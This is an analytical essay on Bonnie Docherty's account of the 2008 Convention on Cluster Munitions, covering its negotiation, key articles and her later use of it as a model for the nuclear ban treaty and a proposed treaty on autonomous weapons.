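# Bonnie Docherty on the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a model for weapons bans

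## From failed talks to a ban, 1974 to 2008

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a 2008 treaty that bans its members from using, making, transferring or stockpiling cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that open and scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. It is part of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and protects civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters. The American lawyer Bonnie Docherty (2009) argued in *Breaking New Ground* that the treaty set precedents for later weapons treaties. She has since used the treaty and its unusual negotiations as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets based on sensor data without further human input.

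Docherty teaches at Harvard Law School and works for Human Rights Watch. She went on field missions for the organization to Afghanistan in 2002, Iraq in 2003, Lebanon in 2006 and Georgia in 2008, and produced a report from each. She also lobbied governments and gave legal advice at the conferences during the negotiations of 2007 and 2008, so her account is a participant's. The most detailed history is *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) by John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations who also watched much of the process from inside. His funding came from Norway, the government that started the process.

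### How cluster munitions work

Aircraft drop cluster munitions, and guns or rocket launchers fire them from the ground. Each container opens in the air and releases dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions. Armed forces wanted the weapon for targets that are spread out or moving, such as airfields and columns of tanks. According to Borrie, one volley of twelve rockets from an American launcher in the 1991 Gulf War could spread more than 7,200 submunitions over 200,000 square meters, or about one for every 28 square meters.

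Cluster munitions cause two kinds of harm. First, nobody aims the individual submunitions, so a strike hits both soldiers and civilians where they share the ground. Second, some submunitions are duds, which fail to explode on impact and can still kill later. Many models trail a ribbon that steadies the fall and arms the fuse by spinning in the air. If the ribbon catches in a tree, or the submunition lands at an angle, the fuse may not fire. The dud is still a live explosive, easily mistaken for a toy or a can, and a plow or a footstep may set it off years later.

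South Lebanon in 2006 became the standard example of both. Docherty cites United Nations estimates that Israel fired about four million submunitions there during its five-week war with Hezbollah that summer, most of them in the last 72 hours, when it knew a ceasefire was close. Hezbollah also fired cluster munitions. UN officials first estimated that about one million submunitions had failed to explode, a failure rate of 25 percent, but deminers later halved that estimate, which lowers the rate to 12.5 percent.

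Both rates are estimates because they depend on an estimated total of four million submunitions, and for more than two years Israel did not tell the clearance teams where it had fired or how much. Both also average over several models, some made in the early 1970s. But even the lower rate is far higher than makers and armies claimed for newer models. Advocates of the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device that Israel used widely in Lebanon, put its reliability at 99 percent. If all four million submunitions had performed that well, they would have left 40,000 duds. By January 2009 duds had killed or injured 320 civilians and deminers.

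### Proposals under the consensus rule

The war in Indochina prompted the first proposal for a ban. In February 1974 Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia asked a diplomatic conference in Geneva to prohibit cluster warheads whose bomblets throw out many small fragments. At a meeting of government experts in Lucerne that autumn, as Borrie recounts, the United States and several European governments attacked the idea. A British delegate objected to treating all cluster bombs alike and said a new model, the BL-755, was certain to detonate on impact. After Britain used the BL-755 in the Falklands in 1982, the British government conceded a failure rate of 5 to 7 percent, and the British charity Landmine Action estimated at least 9.6 percent.

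Docherty counts thirteen states that repeated the call for a ban in 1976, but the call had less support than it appeared to. According to Borrie, an observer at the talks thought that Sweden, which had led the effort, had already lost interest. Delegates moved to subjects on which agreement looked more likely, and the result was the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a framework treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons. Its first three protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and incendiary weapons, and none of them mentions cluster munitions.

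The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if none of them objects. One argument for this rule is that it keeps the states with the largest arsenals in the negotiations, so any agreement they accept will cover the weapons that matter most. But it also allows any one of those states to block a text.

States first worked around the CCW over landmines. In 1996 its members revised their landmine protocol to restrict antipersonnel mines but not ban them, and let states delay some of the restrictions for nine years. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result "woefully inadequate." That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to negotiate a complete ban within a year, outside the CCW. A core group of mostly small and medium-sized states steered the talks, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition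 of charities and campaigners, supplied evidence and public pressure.

The United States joined only for the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997. It asked for exceptions, including one for its minefields in Korea, but found too little support and withdrew its proposals. The other governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty anyway, and the United States did not join it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection would have blocked the treaty.

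Most governments that were worried about cluster munitions still tried the CCW first. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had provided new evidence of harm, and in November 2003 the CCW's members adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which are munitions left behind unexploded or abandoned. Docherty considers the protocol weak. Many of its duties carry qualifiers such as "as far as practicable," its preventive measures are voluntary, and it prohibits no weapon. It also covers only munitions left behind, not the harm done during an attack. In the same month, campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, which grew to about 300 organizations.

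At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, three months after the ceasefire in Lebanon, six states (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden) proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. According to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a history from the campaigners' own research project, 26 states backed it. Britain had worked out a rival text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It provided for one more meeting of experts, to consider how existing law applied to weapons that leave explosive remnants, "with particular focus on cluster munitions." The conference adopted the British text. Mexico dissociated itself from the outcome, and 25 governments issued a declaration calling for an agreement that included prohibitions.

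### The case for staying in the CCW

Opponents of a separate treaty argued, among other things, that existing law was sufficient. International humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and the Australian legal scholar Timothy McCormack had reported to the CCW in March 2006 that existing rules were adequate, provided that states implemented them. Britain's ambassador, John Duncan, took this to mean that seeking new law was "both counterproductive and unnecessary." But when delegates cited the report as grounds for doing nothing, McCormack told them that this was not good enough.

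Defenders' second argument was that an army without cluster munitions would need far more high explosive to destroy the same military target, which would do more harm to anyone nearby. This may be true for some targets. But showing that cluster munitions do less harm to civilians would require figures for the harm caused by the alternative and by duds, and evidence from the field contradicted defenders' claims about reliability.

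The argument against leaving the CCW was harder to dismiss. Ronald Bettauer, who led the American delegation, said that going outside the CCW "is not healthy" for it and would weaken the wider effort to develop the law. The CCW's members included the major military powers, which a breakaway treaty would lack. Docherty allows that a CCW protocol, though much weaker, might win over the United States and Russia. But that mattered only if the CCW could produce an agreement. In November 2007, after another year of discussion, its members again failed to agree on a mandate for a binding instrument and settled for an undertaking to "negotiate a proposal," which they were still doing in 2009.

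### The Oslo Process

Norway's governing coalition had pledged in October 2005 to work for an international ban, and in June 2006 the government suspended use of its own cluster munitions. On 17 November 2006, the last day of the review conference, Norway's delegation announced that the country would invite willing governments to Oslo to begin separate negotiations.

Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 endorsed the Oslo Declaration; Japan, Poland and Romania did not. The 46 promised that by the end of 2008 they would conclude a binding treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians." They had not settled whether that meant all cluster munitions or only the worst. The Monitor describes the ambiguity as intentional. It allowed governments that wanted to keep part of their stocks to sign alongside those that wanted a total ban. Norway, Austria,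 Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru then ran the process as a core group, which the Holy See later joined.

In Lima in May 2007, 67 states discussed a first draft, largely modeled on the Mine Ban Treaty. It excluded munitions whose submunitions detect and engage point targets. For the next conference, in Vienna in December, the core group replaced this exclusion with a blank, which shifted the burden of proof to any government that wanted an exception to show that its weapon did not cause unacceptable harm. Many of the 138 states in Vienna had hoped to exempt submunitions with self-destruct devices. Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defense research establishment and the bomb-disposal specialist Colin King presented a study there of the M85 in testing and in combat, which refuted the claim that it was 99 percent reliable.

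The process nearly broke down in Wellington in February 2008. Fourteen governments that called themselves like-minded, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, pressed for exceptions, a transition period during which they could keep using the weapon, and protection when they fought alongside allies outside the treaty. The chair refused to reopen the draft, which went to Dublin unchanged with the fourteen's proposals in an attached compendium. Only governments that endorsed the Wellington Declaration could take full part in the final negotiations. Eighty-two endorsed it there and more did so later, so every state with a vote in Dublin had already committed itself to concluding a ban of some kind.

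Campaigners from the Cluster Munition Coalition were present throughout the negotiations. Docherty sees their more direct part in the deliberations as the main difference from the landmine talks. In Dublin the coalition had formal observer status and 284 people from 61 countries, who spoke in sessions, advised diplomats and handed out critiques of proposed amendments. They included survivors, one of whom, Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who lost his hands and feet to an American submunition, addressed the opening ceremony.

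The voting rule in Dublin mattered even though nobody used it. Delegates had to seek general agreement first, but if they failed, two-thirds of those voting could decide a matter of substance. If all 107 states entitled to vote had done so, it would have taken 36 to block a text, and the like-minded states numbered fourteen. On 28 May the conference's president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, presented a compromise text that gave them a clause on joint military operations but no transition period, and no state refused it. The conference formally adopted the text on 30 May 2008, fifteen months after the Oslo Declaration.

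### Who adopted the treaty, and who stayed out

Docherty has published two figures for the number of states that adopted the convention. Her 2009 article gives 107. Her earlier commentary, *Cluster munitions convention is an international humanitarian law milestone*, written just after the conference, gives 111, as does RTÉ's news report from the day of the adoption, *Cluster bomb treaty formally adopted*. The higher number probably circulated at the conference. The official record confirms 107. The *Final Document* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions names 107 participating states and lists 20 more as observers. There is no roll call to check because delegates adopted the text by acclamation, according to the conference's *Summary Record of Fourth Session of the Plenary and Closing Ceremony* (2008).

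The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil, all major holders of cluster munitions, shunned the process throughout. Docherty stresses that more than two-thirds of the countries that had used, produced or stockpiled the weapon attended at least some of the meetings, and that this gave the process authority. Her figure counts countries rather than weapons, however, and the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* points out that the treaty's backers did not include the holders of most of the world's stockpiles. Borrie cites an estimate that the United States alone had nearly a billion submunitions in 1994.

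In August 2008 Russia and Georgia, neither of which had attended the Dublin conference, used cluster munitions in their war over South Ossetia. On 3 December the treaty opened for signature in Oslo, and 94 states signed.

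## The 2009 article and the precedents it identified

Docherty published *Breaking New Ground* in November 2009. By late September of that year, 100 states had signed the convention and 21 had ratified it, nine short of the 30 needed to bring it into force. She argued that the treaty mattered beyond cluster munitions because it extended the rules of earlier weapons treaties, created new duties, and anticipated the problem of non-state armed groups.

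Here "precedent" loosely means wording that many governments have already accepted and that later drafters can reuse. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and diplomats who draft the next one are free to ignore it. Docherty had earlier looked for precedents for the cluster munitions convention itself. In *A Historical Argument for a Cluster Munitions Convention*, Docherty (2007) drew on older weapons treaties to work out which provisions advocates would accept and states could achieve. The 2009 article's section on clearance borrows from a memorandum she co-wrote to lobby delegates to the Wellington conference.

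### A ban joined to a duty to clean up

In Dublin, the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted a text whose Article 1 bans cluster munitions. The ban also covers developing them and helping anyone else do what the treaty forbids. The words "never under any circumstances" extend it to civil wars and, according to Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* (2010), a book-length guide to the convention, to training exercises. Later articles add positive obligations, which require states to destroy their stockpiles within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten, and help victims. States can ask to extend both deadlines, but they cannot opt out of individual articles.

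Docherty argues that earlier treaties dealt either with weapons that worked as intended or with weapons that failed. Bans on use go back to the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed certain projectiles. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war covers munitions that failed, but bans none. The Mine Ban Treaty both bans antipersonnel mines and requires states to clear them, but Docherty distinguishes it on the ground that a mine that explodes under a farmer's foot years after a war is working as its makers intended, whereas a submunition that does the same has malfunctioned. On this view, the Convention on Cluster Munitions was the first treaty to combine a ban with clean-up duties for a weapon that victims were never supposed to set off.

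The distinction is correct but only modestly new. The drafters took the structure from the Mine Ban Treaty, and the two cases hardly differ for people living on the land. Riordan (2014), who was a senior judge in New Zealand's military courts, observes in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* that a cluster munition strike has much the same practical effect as strewing a field with mines. Docherty draws the more interesting inference that if a treaty can require clean-up after a weapon that should have left nothing behind, negotiators can ask for the same where a weapon's by-products contaminate the environment.

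### The five-criteria test

A ban needs a definition, and Article 2 starts with a broad one: any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then takes out some munitions that nobody had objected to, such as those that release flares or smoke. The contested part is Article 2(2)(c), which takes out munitions that meet all five of these criteria:

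1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for instance when a battery runs out.

The limits on number and weight and the requirement to engage a single target address the harm during an attack. Without a minimum weight, makers could pack in more and smaller submunitions. The two electronic features address duds. If the main fuse fails, the submunition should destroy itself, and if that fails too, it should deactivate.

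The German SMArt-155 artillery shell carries two submunitions, which is within the limit on number. Docherty, relying on a briefing paper by the Cluster Munition Coalition, treats it as meeting the other four criteria too and therefore as lawful. She puts only two other existing weapons in the same class, the French and Swedish BONUS and the discontinued American SADARM, which also carry two submunitions each. Hulme (2009), in *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention*, was less certain and left the German shell's status for a future review conference to settle. Hulme, a lawyer at the University of Essex with no declared part in the negotiations, also noted that Britain had ordered the shell in November 2007.

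The convention bans the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which Docherty describes as similar to SADARM but with more submunitions. A weapon must meet every criterion to be exempt, so having ten submunitions is enough to bring it within the ban, however good its sensors and fuses are. An American law of December 2007 instead tied exports of cluster munitions to a failure rate below 1 percent, and according to Human Rights Watch the Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the only existing American model that it still allowed. The convention's drafters had seen the M85 fall short of its 99 percent reliability figure in Lebanon, and they wrote no failure rate into the text.

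The criteria did not entirely avoid the problem, though, because they describe how a submunition is built. One that has both electronic backups but still fails in a muddy field would satisfy them. Docherty emphasizes the opening phrase of Article 2(2)(c), which says the exclusion is meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions." In her view, this pushes governments to consider what a weapon does and not only how it is made. But Human Rights Watch conceded a year later that the phrase explains the criteria and is not one of them. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) repeats the five criteria but omits the phrase. There was also little evidence from the field. As of 2010, no army had used the German weapon or the French and Swedish one in combat, and SADARM had been used only in Iraq in 2003.

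Docherty calls the ban "complete as well as absolute," arguing that the text has exclusions (weapons that are not cluster munitions) but no exemptions (cluster munitions that states may keep). Hulme calls it comprehensive but not absolute. Under either description, a state party may own a shell that releases two guided submunitions, provided it meets the criteria. Docherty admits that a treaty without any exclusions would have been stronger.

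The definition grew out of the Vienna draft, whose blank space put the burden of proof on governments that wanted exceptions. Under general humanitarian law, by contrast, a weapon is lawful until somebody shows that it is indiscriminate, so for decades critics had to make the case against each type. Most of the exclusions that governments proposed in Wellington rested on a single feature or on less demanding combinations of features, and none of those were adopted.

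This shift had its clearest effect before the treaty's text was final. Afterwards, the Cluster Munition Coalition argued that producers and users should still have to show that their excluded weapons do not behave like cluster munitions, but the treaty gives nobody the power to make them do so. Hulme points out that it lacks both inspections and the mandatory fact-finding procedure of the Mine Ban Treaty.

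Docherty thought the definition could also help in challenging other weapons. Richard Moyes, the coalition's lead advocate on definitions in Dublin, told her that the definition's condemnation of area effects was a "huge benchmark" for doing so. Her example is an ordinary 155-millimeter artillery shell, which throws about 2,000 metal fragments up to 300 meters. She thought states should ban the use of such shells in populated areas, though she did not expect them to ban the shells outright.

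### Help for victims

Docherty ranks victim assistance as the convention's greatest advance. She compares it with one sentence in the Mine Ban Treaty, which requires each state party "in a position to do so" to help with the care, rehabilitation and reintegration of mine victims. Any government, including that of the country where the victims lived, could say it was not in such a position.

She identifies five changes. The convention is the first weapons treaty to define victims, and its definition covers the dead and injured, people who have lost income or been unable to exercise their rights, and affected families and communities. It devotes a separate article, Article 5, to victim assistance, under which each state must assess needs, draw up a plan with a budget and timetable, consult victims and put one government office in charge. It requires states to report on their progress. It uses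 the word "shall" for these duties without the old qualifier. It also ties assistance to human rights law by citing in its preamble the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which had come into force a few weeks before the cluster munitions convention was adopted.

If a farmer in Laos loses a leg to a dud, Article 5 requires Laos to provide medical treatment, rehabilitation, psychological support and help returning to economic and social life. The farmer's family counts as victims too. Wording like that of the Mine Ban Treaty would require only some form of care from some state that felt able to help. Under Article 5, Laos also must not favor the farmer over people disabled in other ways, a rule Hulme thinks is necessary to prevent odd disparities between victims of different weapons.

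Docherty defends placing the main duty on the affected state because human rights law generally makes a government responsible for its own people. This arrangement also gives victims a specific government to hold to account. But the bombed country pays first, and other states must help with the cost only if they are "in a position to do so." Article 6 therefore keeps the qualifier that Docherty criticizes in the Mine Ban Treaty. At the Dublin conference, some governments proposed making past users of cluster munitions responsible for victims as well, but the conference did not adopt this. Article 5 requires a state to provide assistance "adequately," which the treaty does not define.

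Even so, this is the best supported of her claims. Hulme also calls the provisions on victims ground-breaking, and Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation* (2009) likewise found that the convention strengthened the links between humanitarian and human rights law.

### Past users and clearance

Article 4 also requires the affected state to clear its own land. Riordan notes that this may oblige the victim of an attack to clean up what an aggressor dropped. If one state party used cluster munitions on another's territory before the treaty took effect for the user, Article 4(4) provides that the user is "strongly encouraged" to help with money, equipment, experts or information.

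Docherty presents Article 4(4) as the first provision in a weapons treaty to place special responsibility on past users regardless of when the use occurred. It combines two elements that appear separately in the nearest precedent, the CCW's 2003 protocol. One article of the protocol requires users to assist with clearance "where feasible," but only after future conflicts. Another covers remnants that already existed, but calls for help from every state able to give it and does not single out the users.

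The duty became weaker in the process. Early drafts provided that past users "shall" assist. According to Hulme, governments that had used the weapon feared obligations reaching back thirty years or more; they failed to remove the provision but got "shall" replaced. Docherty records the change in a footnote and finds it encouraging that initial opponents accepted any responsibility. Riordan writes that many affected states had hoped for more.

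Docherty describes a stronger obligation than the convention's text contains. She writes that the convention "imposes responsibility" on user states, and her conclusion lists "retroactive user state responsibility for clearance" among its new obligations. But a past user that provides no help does not violate the convention. The only "shall" in the paragraph applies to states that have already chosen to help, whose assistance must include any information they have on the types, numbers and locations of the munitions. Clearance teams in Lebanon knew the value of this information because they had to work without it. But the paragraph did not help Lebanon, because it applies only between states parties and Israel had not joined.

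Docherty supports the principle with examples from other areas of law. US environmental law makes polluters pay for contamination that predates the law, and the law of treaties allows states to accept responsibility for past conduct. These examples show that governments could have agreed to a retroactive duty. In Dublin they agreed only to encourage it, so later negotiators can build on the principle but will have to write any binding rule themselves.

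### Fighting alongside states outside the treaty

Article 21 was also new. Its first two paragraphs require states parties to urge others to join, to tell their allies about their own obligations under the treaty, and to make their "best efforts" to discourage the use of cluster munitions. The Mine Ban Treaty has only a line in its preamble about the desirability of every state joining. Docherty considers the two paragraphs in Article 21 a clear gain.

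The like-minded states, mostly American allies, obtained paragraphs 3 and 4, on joint military operations, in Dublin. Paragraph 3 allows military cooperation with states outside the treaty "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1," which bans assistance. Under paragraph 4, a state party still may not itself produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions, or "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions is within its "exclusive control."

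On the permissive reading of Article 21, an officer from a state party may identify a target for American aircraft, even knowing that they will probably drop cluster bombs. On this reading, the word "notwithstanding" sets Article 1 aside during joint operations, and paragraph 4 is a complete list of what remains prohibited, which does not include identifying targets. The same reasoning would let a state party refuel trucks that carry cluster munitions, or host an American stockpile, since paragraph 4 bars a state only from stockpiling the weapon "itself." Some governments that had pressed for Article 21 told Human Rights Watch informally that even deliberate assistance was allowed.

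Docherty prefers the strict reading, under which the officer may have broken the treaty. She reads paragraph 3 as confirming that merely serving in a coalition with a state that uses cluster munitions is no violation, and paragraph 4 as giving examples of what Article 1 still forbids. Her argument rests on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms, in their context and in light of its object and purpose. The preamble to the Convention on Cluster Munitions gives its purpose as ending the suffering from these weapons "for all time." An article that requires states to discourage use in paragraph 2 cannot sensibly allow them to assist with it in paragraph 3.

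The appeal to paragraph 2 is persuasive because it relies on the text, not just the treaty's general aims. The word "notwithstanding" is harder for Docherty to explain. If Article 1 never prohibited mere participation, there was no need for paragraph 3 to set it aside. One reply is that a clause can usefully remove doubt even if it changes nothing, and some governments said they wanted the article to protect their soldiers from prosecution for accidental assistance. But purpose is only one element of the Vienna rule, and Article 21 had its own purpose, which was to keep America's allies in the treaty.

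Riordan's reading falls between the two. On this reading, troops who need an ally's air support to survive can seldom choose which bombs the ally drops, and they do not breach the convention if it drops cluster munitions. But the article does not permit a state to ask a partner to do what the state itself may not. Ireland, Iceland and Norway publicly supported the strict reading. Hulme thought that the ban on assistance had "avoided being weakened," but did not discuss paragraphs 3 and 4.

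Docherty acknowledged that the meaning of Article 21 was unsettled and that the laws and statements of individual governments might decide it. She was equally cautious about the provision as a precedent. Earlier treaties, including those on chemical and biological weapons, ban assistance without any clause on joint operations, and she hoped the next treaty would follow them.

### Armed groups outside state control

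The convention mentions armed groups once, in the preamble, where the states parties resolve that such groups "shall not, under any circumstances, be permitted" to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Docherty calls this the first reference to armed groups by name in a weapons treaty and infers that governments have a duty to control armed groups on their territory. Hezbollah fired 118 cluster munitions into Israel in 2006, but Hulme considered the threat from such groups still latent.

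The preamble's clause on armed groups is the weakest of the precedents Docherty identifies. Preambles create no obligations, and she calls the clause "only a statement of resolve." The convention's binding rules that affect armed groups are more general. States may not transfer the weapon to "anyone" or assist "anyone" in using it, and they must punish violations on territory they control. The Mine Ban Treaty had similar rules. States had already gone further outside weapons law, in the 2000 protocol on child soldiers. As Docherty explains, a binding article of that protocol addresses armed groups directly and requires governments to take all feasible measures to prevent those groups from recruiting children. The convention's clause describes the groups in much the same words but leaves out the duty on governments.

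### Two predictions

Docherty expected the treaty to stigmatize cluster munitions and so restrain even states that had not joined. She predicted that international support for the ban would make future use politically difficult. She also thought pressure from allies might end American use altogether, which would make much of the dispute over Article 21 moot.

Docherty's evidence was the Mine Ban Treaty. She writes that the United States never joined it but has laid no new mines since its adoption, because the treaty stigmatized the weapon. But in a footnote she cites a finding that the United States had not used mines since the Gulf War of 1991, six years before the treaty existed, so stigma from the treaty cannot explain the first part of that record. Cluster munitions present the same problem, since according to Hulme, American forces had not used them in Iraq since 2003, well before the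 Oslo Process. Hulme also doubted that the two weapons were comparable, because most states outside the Mine Ban Treaty had largely given up mines, while the major users of cluster munitions had not given them up.

Docherty also predicted that later treaties would copy the convention's provisions. Ken Rutherford, who led the Cluster Munition Coalition's work on victim assistance, told her that this convention would be the standard for any future treaty that dealt with victims. She had a good example of such copying in the CCW's 2003 protocol, whose drafters had taken the Mine Ban Treaty's sentence on victims almost word for word, including the phrase "in a position to do so."

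## Carrying the model to autonomous weapons, 2010 to 2022

After 2009 Docherty moved from the precedents in the Convention on Cluster Munitions to the general approach she thought it exemplified. In *Ending Civilian Suffering*, Docherty (2013) sorted weapons treaties by purpose. Security disarmament protects states from one another, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does. Hybrid disarmament, which includes the CCW and its protocols, weighs military interests against human suffering. Humanitarian disarmament aims to end civilian suffering, and at that time only the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions fully belonged to it.

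Docherty (2019) described humanitarian disarmament by its purpose, process and provisions in a Hiroshima lecture, *Humanitarian Disarmament, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and Japan*. Its purpose is to reduce the human and environmental damage that weapons cause, putting the safety of people before the security of states. Its process brings campaigners, survivors and international organizations into the talks alongside willing governments. Its provisions combine bans, which prevent future harm, with duties to clear land and help victims.

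Docherty's argument relied heavily on the cluster munitions treaty. She said that nobody knew in 1999 whether the Mine Ban Treaty was an aberration, and that the 2008 convention proved it was not. Two treaties, the second modeled on the first, are weak evidence for a general approach. She also cited the failure of a weaker, US-backed CCW protocol on cluster munitions. The final draft of November 2011 would have banned some types, allowed others for twelve years and left the rest legal indefinitely. The negotiations ended when fifty states, almost all of which had joined the convention, declared that there was no consensus. The consensus rule, which had usually worked against supporters of the ban, this time let them block the weaker protocol.

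### What the nuclear ban treaty took over

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017, was a better test of whether later drafters would copy the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Docherty took an active part in the negotiations. That June, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2017), where she works, wrote a paper on victim assistance for the negotiators and annexed articles of the convention for them to draw on.

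The nuclear treaty's drafters drew heavily on the cluster munitions treaty's provisions on helping victims. Article 6 of the nuclear treaty requires the same kinds of help as Article 5 of the earlier treaty, from medical care to social and economic inclusion. The British organization Article 36 (2022) traces the nuclear treaty's reference to human rights law to the earlier treaty as well. During the talks, Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Ban Daily* reported that Brazil, Ireland, Ghana, the Holy See, Mozambique and the Philippines argued for removing the qualifier "in a position to do so" from the draft duty to help victims. The final treaty omits the phrase from the duty on affected states but keeps it in the article on help from other states.

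The drafters went further than the convention in two respects. They required affected states to take measures toward cleaning up contaminated environments, as Docherty had suggested in 2009. They also obliged states that had used or tested nuclear weapons to provide "adequate assistance," whereas the cluster munitions treaty only encourages past users to help. But every nuclear-armed state boycotted the negotiations, so the governments that wrote this duty would not have to provide the assistance themselves. The main burden still falls on the country that suffered the explosions. *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it*, a critical article on the treaty, questions this arrangement.

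The 2009 prediction that the convention would become the standard for helping victims therefore held for the next major weapons ban. Docherty later credited other treaties as well. In *The origins and influence of victim assistance* (2022), she and Alicia Sanders-Zakre trace the idea to three treaties, including the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The convention's approach was also easier to borrow because advocates who knew the text showed it to delegates, and because nuclear weapons, like cluster munitions, had left identifiable victims and contaminated land.

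### *Losing Humanity* and the campaign

When Docherty took up the subject, some weapons already fitted the definition of an autonomous weapons system. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that an operator launches toward an area where there may be enemy radar. It circles until its sensor picks up a matching signal, then dives into the source, so no person chooses the particular radar it attacks.

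Docherty was the lead author of *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published in November 2012. It concerned "fully autonomous weapons," which would choose and attack targets with little or no human involvement, and it cited predictions that these might exist within 20 to 30 years. Its main argument rested on international humanitarian law, which requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Doing so often depends on reading people's intentions. In the report's example, a frightened mother runs toward her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognize that she is afraid and that the children are playing, but a machine might detect only a running person and two armed ones. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and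 Docherty doubted that a program could make that judgment.

Her other objections depended less on what machines could perceive. She argued that robots lack the compassion that might restrain them, that leaders may go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers, and that it is unclear whether a commander, a programmer or a manufacturer should answer for an unlawful killing. The report called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of such weapons.

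The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began work in April 2013. Human Rights Watch (2013) argued at the launch that a ban had to come before investment and military doctrine made the technology impossible to stop. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that the CCW's 117 members agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts on the subject. By May 2020 the coalition had 160 member organizations in 66 countries, and 30 states supported a ban.

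### The treaty the campaign proposed

By then the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted more than a ban. Its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which Docherty's two institutions had prepared and first distributed in November 2019, outlines a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), published in October with Docherty as lead writer, matched each part of the outline with existing law. It responded to governments that expected a treaty to be very hard to write because the technology was new.

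The proposal begins with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The duty would apply to police as well as armies, and because it governs conduct, drafters would not need to foresee every machine. The proposal would also ban two groups of weapons. The first is systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, for instance because machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. The second is systems that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. Positive obligations would ensure that people keep control when they use any other weapon the treaty covers.

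Meaningful human control has three components in this scheme:

- **Decision-making:** the operator understands the surroundings and how the system works, including what it might identify as a target, and has time to deliberate.
- **Technology:** the system is reliable and predictable, passes relevant information to the operator, and lets a person intervene after activation.
- **Operation:** limits apply to the types of target, the area, the duration, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the attack.

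None of these is enough alone. The campaign preferred "control" to "judgment" or "intervention" because it is broader, and added "meaningful" to rule out superficial control. But the proposal sets no thresholds, whereas the cluster munitions treaty could use numbers such as "fewer than ten" submunitions and "more than four kilograms." An operator who sends a Harpy over a small area for ten minutes has more control than one who sends it over a province for nine hours, and negotiators would have to decide where control stops being meaningful.

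The combination of bans and rules became known as the two-tier approach. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots promoted a leaflet by Article 36 that explains it with diagrams. Under this approach, a drone that identifies people by body heat and attacks them would be illegal. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would be legal only if the crew kept enough control over where, when and against what it fired. The cluster munitions treaty has no such middle category, so it places no restrictions on a munition that passes the five-criteria test.

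The table sets out the precedents that Human Rights Watch cites for each part of the proposal.

| Part of the proposal | Main precedents cited | Role of the cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|
| General duty of human control | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), on distinguishing civilians from combatants; Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | None in substance. Its article headed "General Obligations" contains specific bans |
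| Banning weapons as morally or legally unacceptable | Mine Ban Treaty; nuclear ban treaty | A main example, with the Oslo Declaration's phrase "unacceptable harm to civilians" |
| Banning development, production and use, in war and peace | Chemical Weapons Convention; Mine Ban Treaty; nuclear ban treaty | A main example |
| Ban on systems without human control | Mine Ban Treaty; biological and chemical weapons conventions | None |
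| Ban on systems that target people | Universal Declaration of Human Rights; International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Supporting example, from its references to victims' dignity and non-discrimination |
| Positive obligations | Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack; Arms Trade Treaty, on assessing exports | None specific |
| Meaning of human control | Command responsibility in criminal law; pollution control in environmental law; published principles for AI | None |

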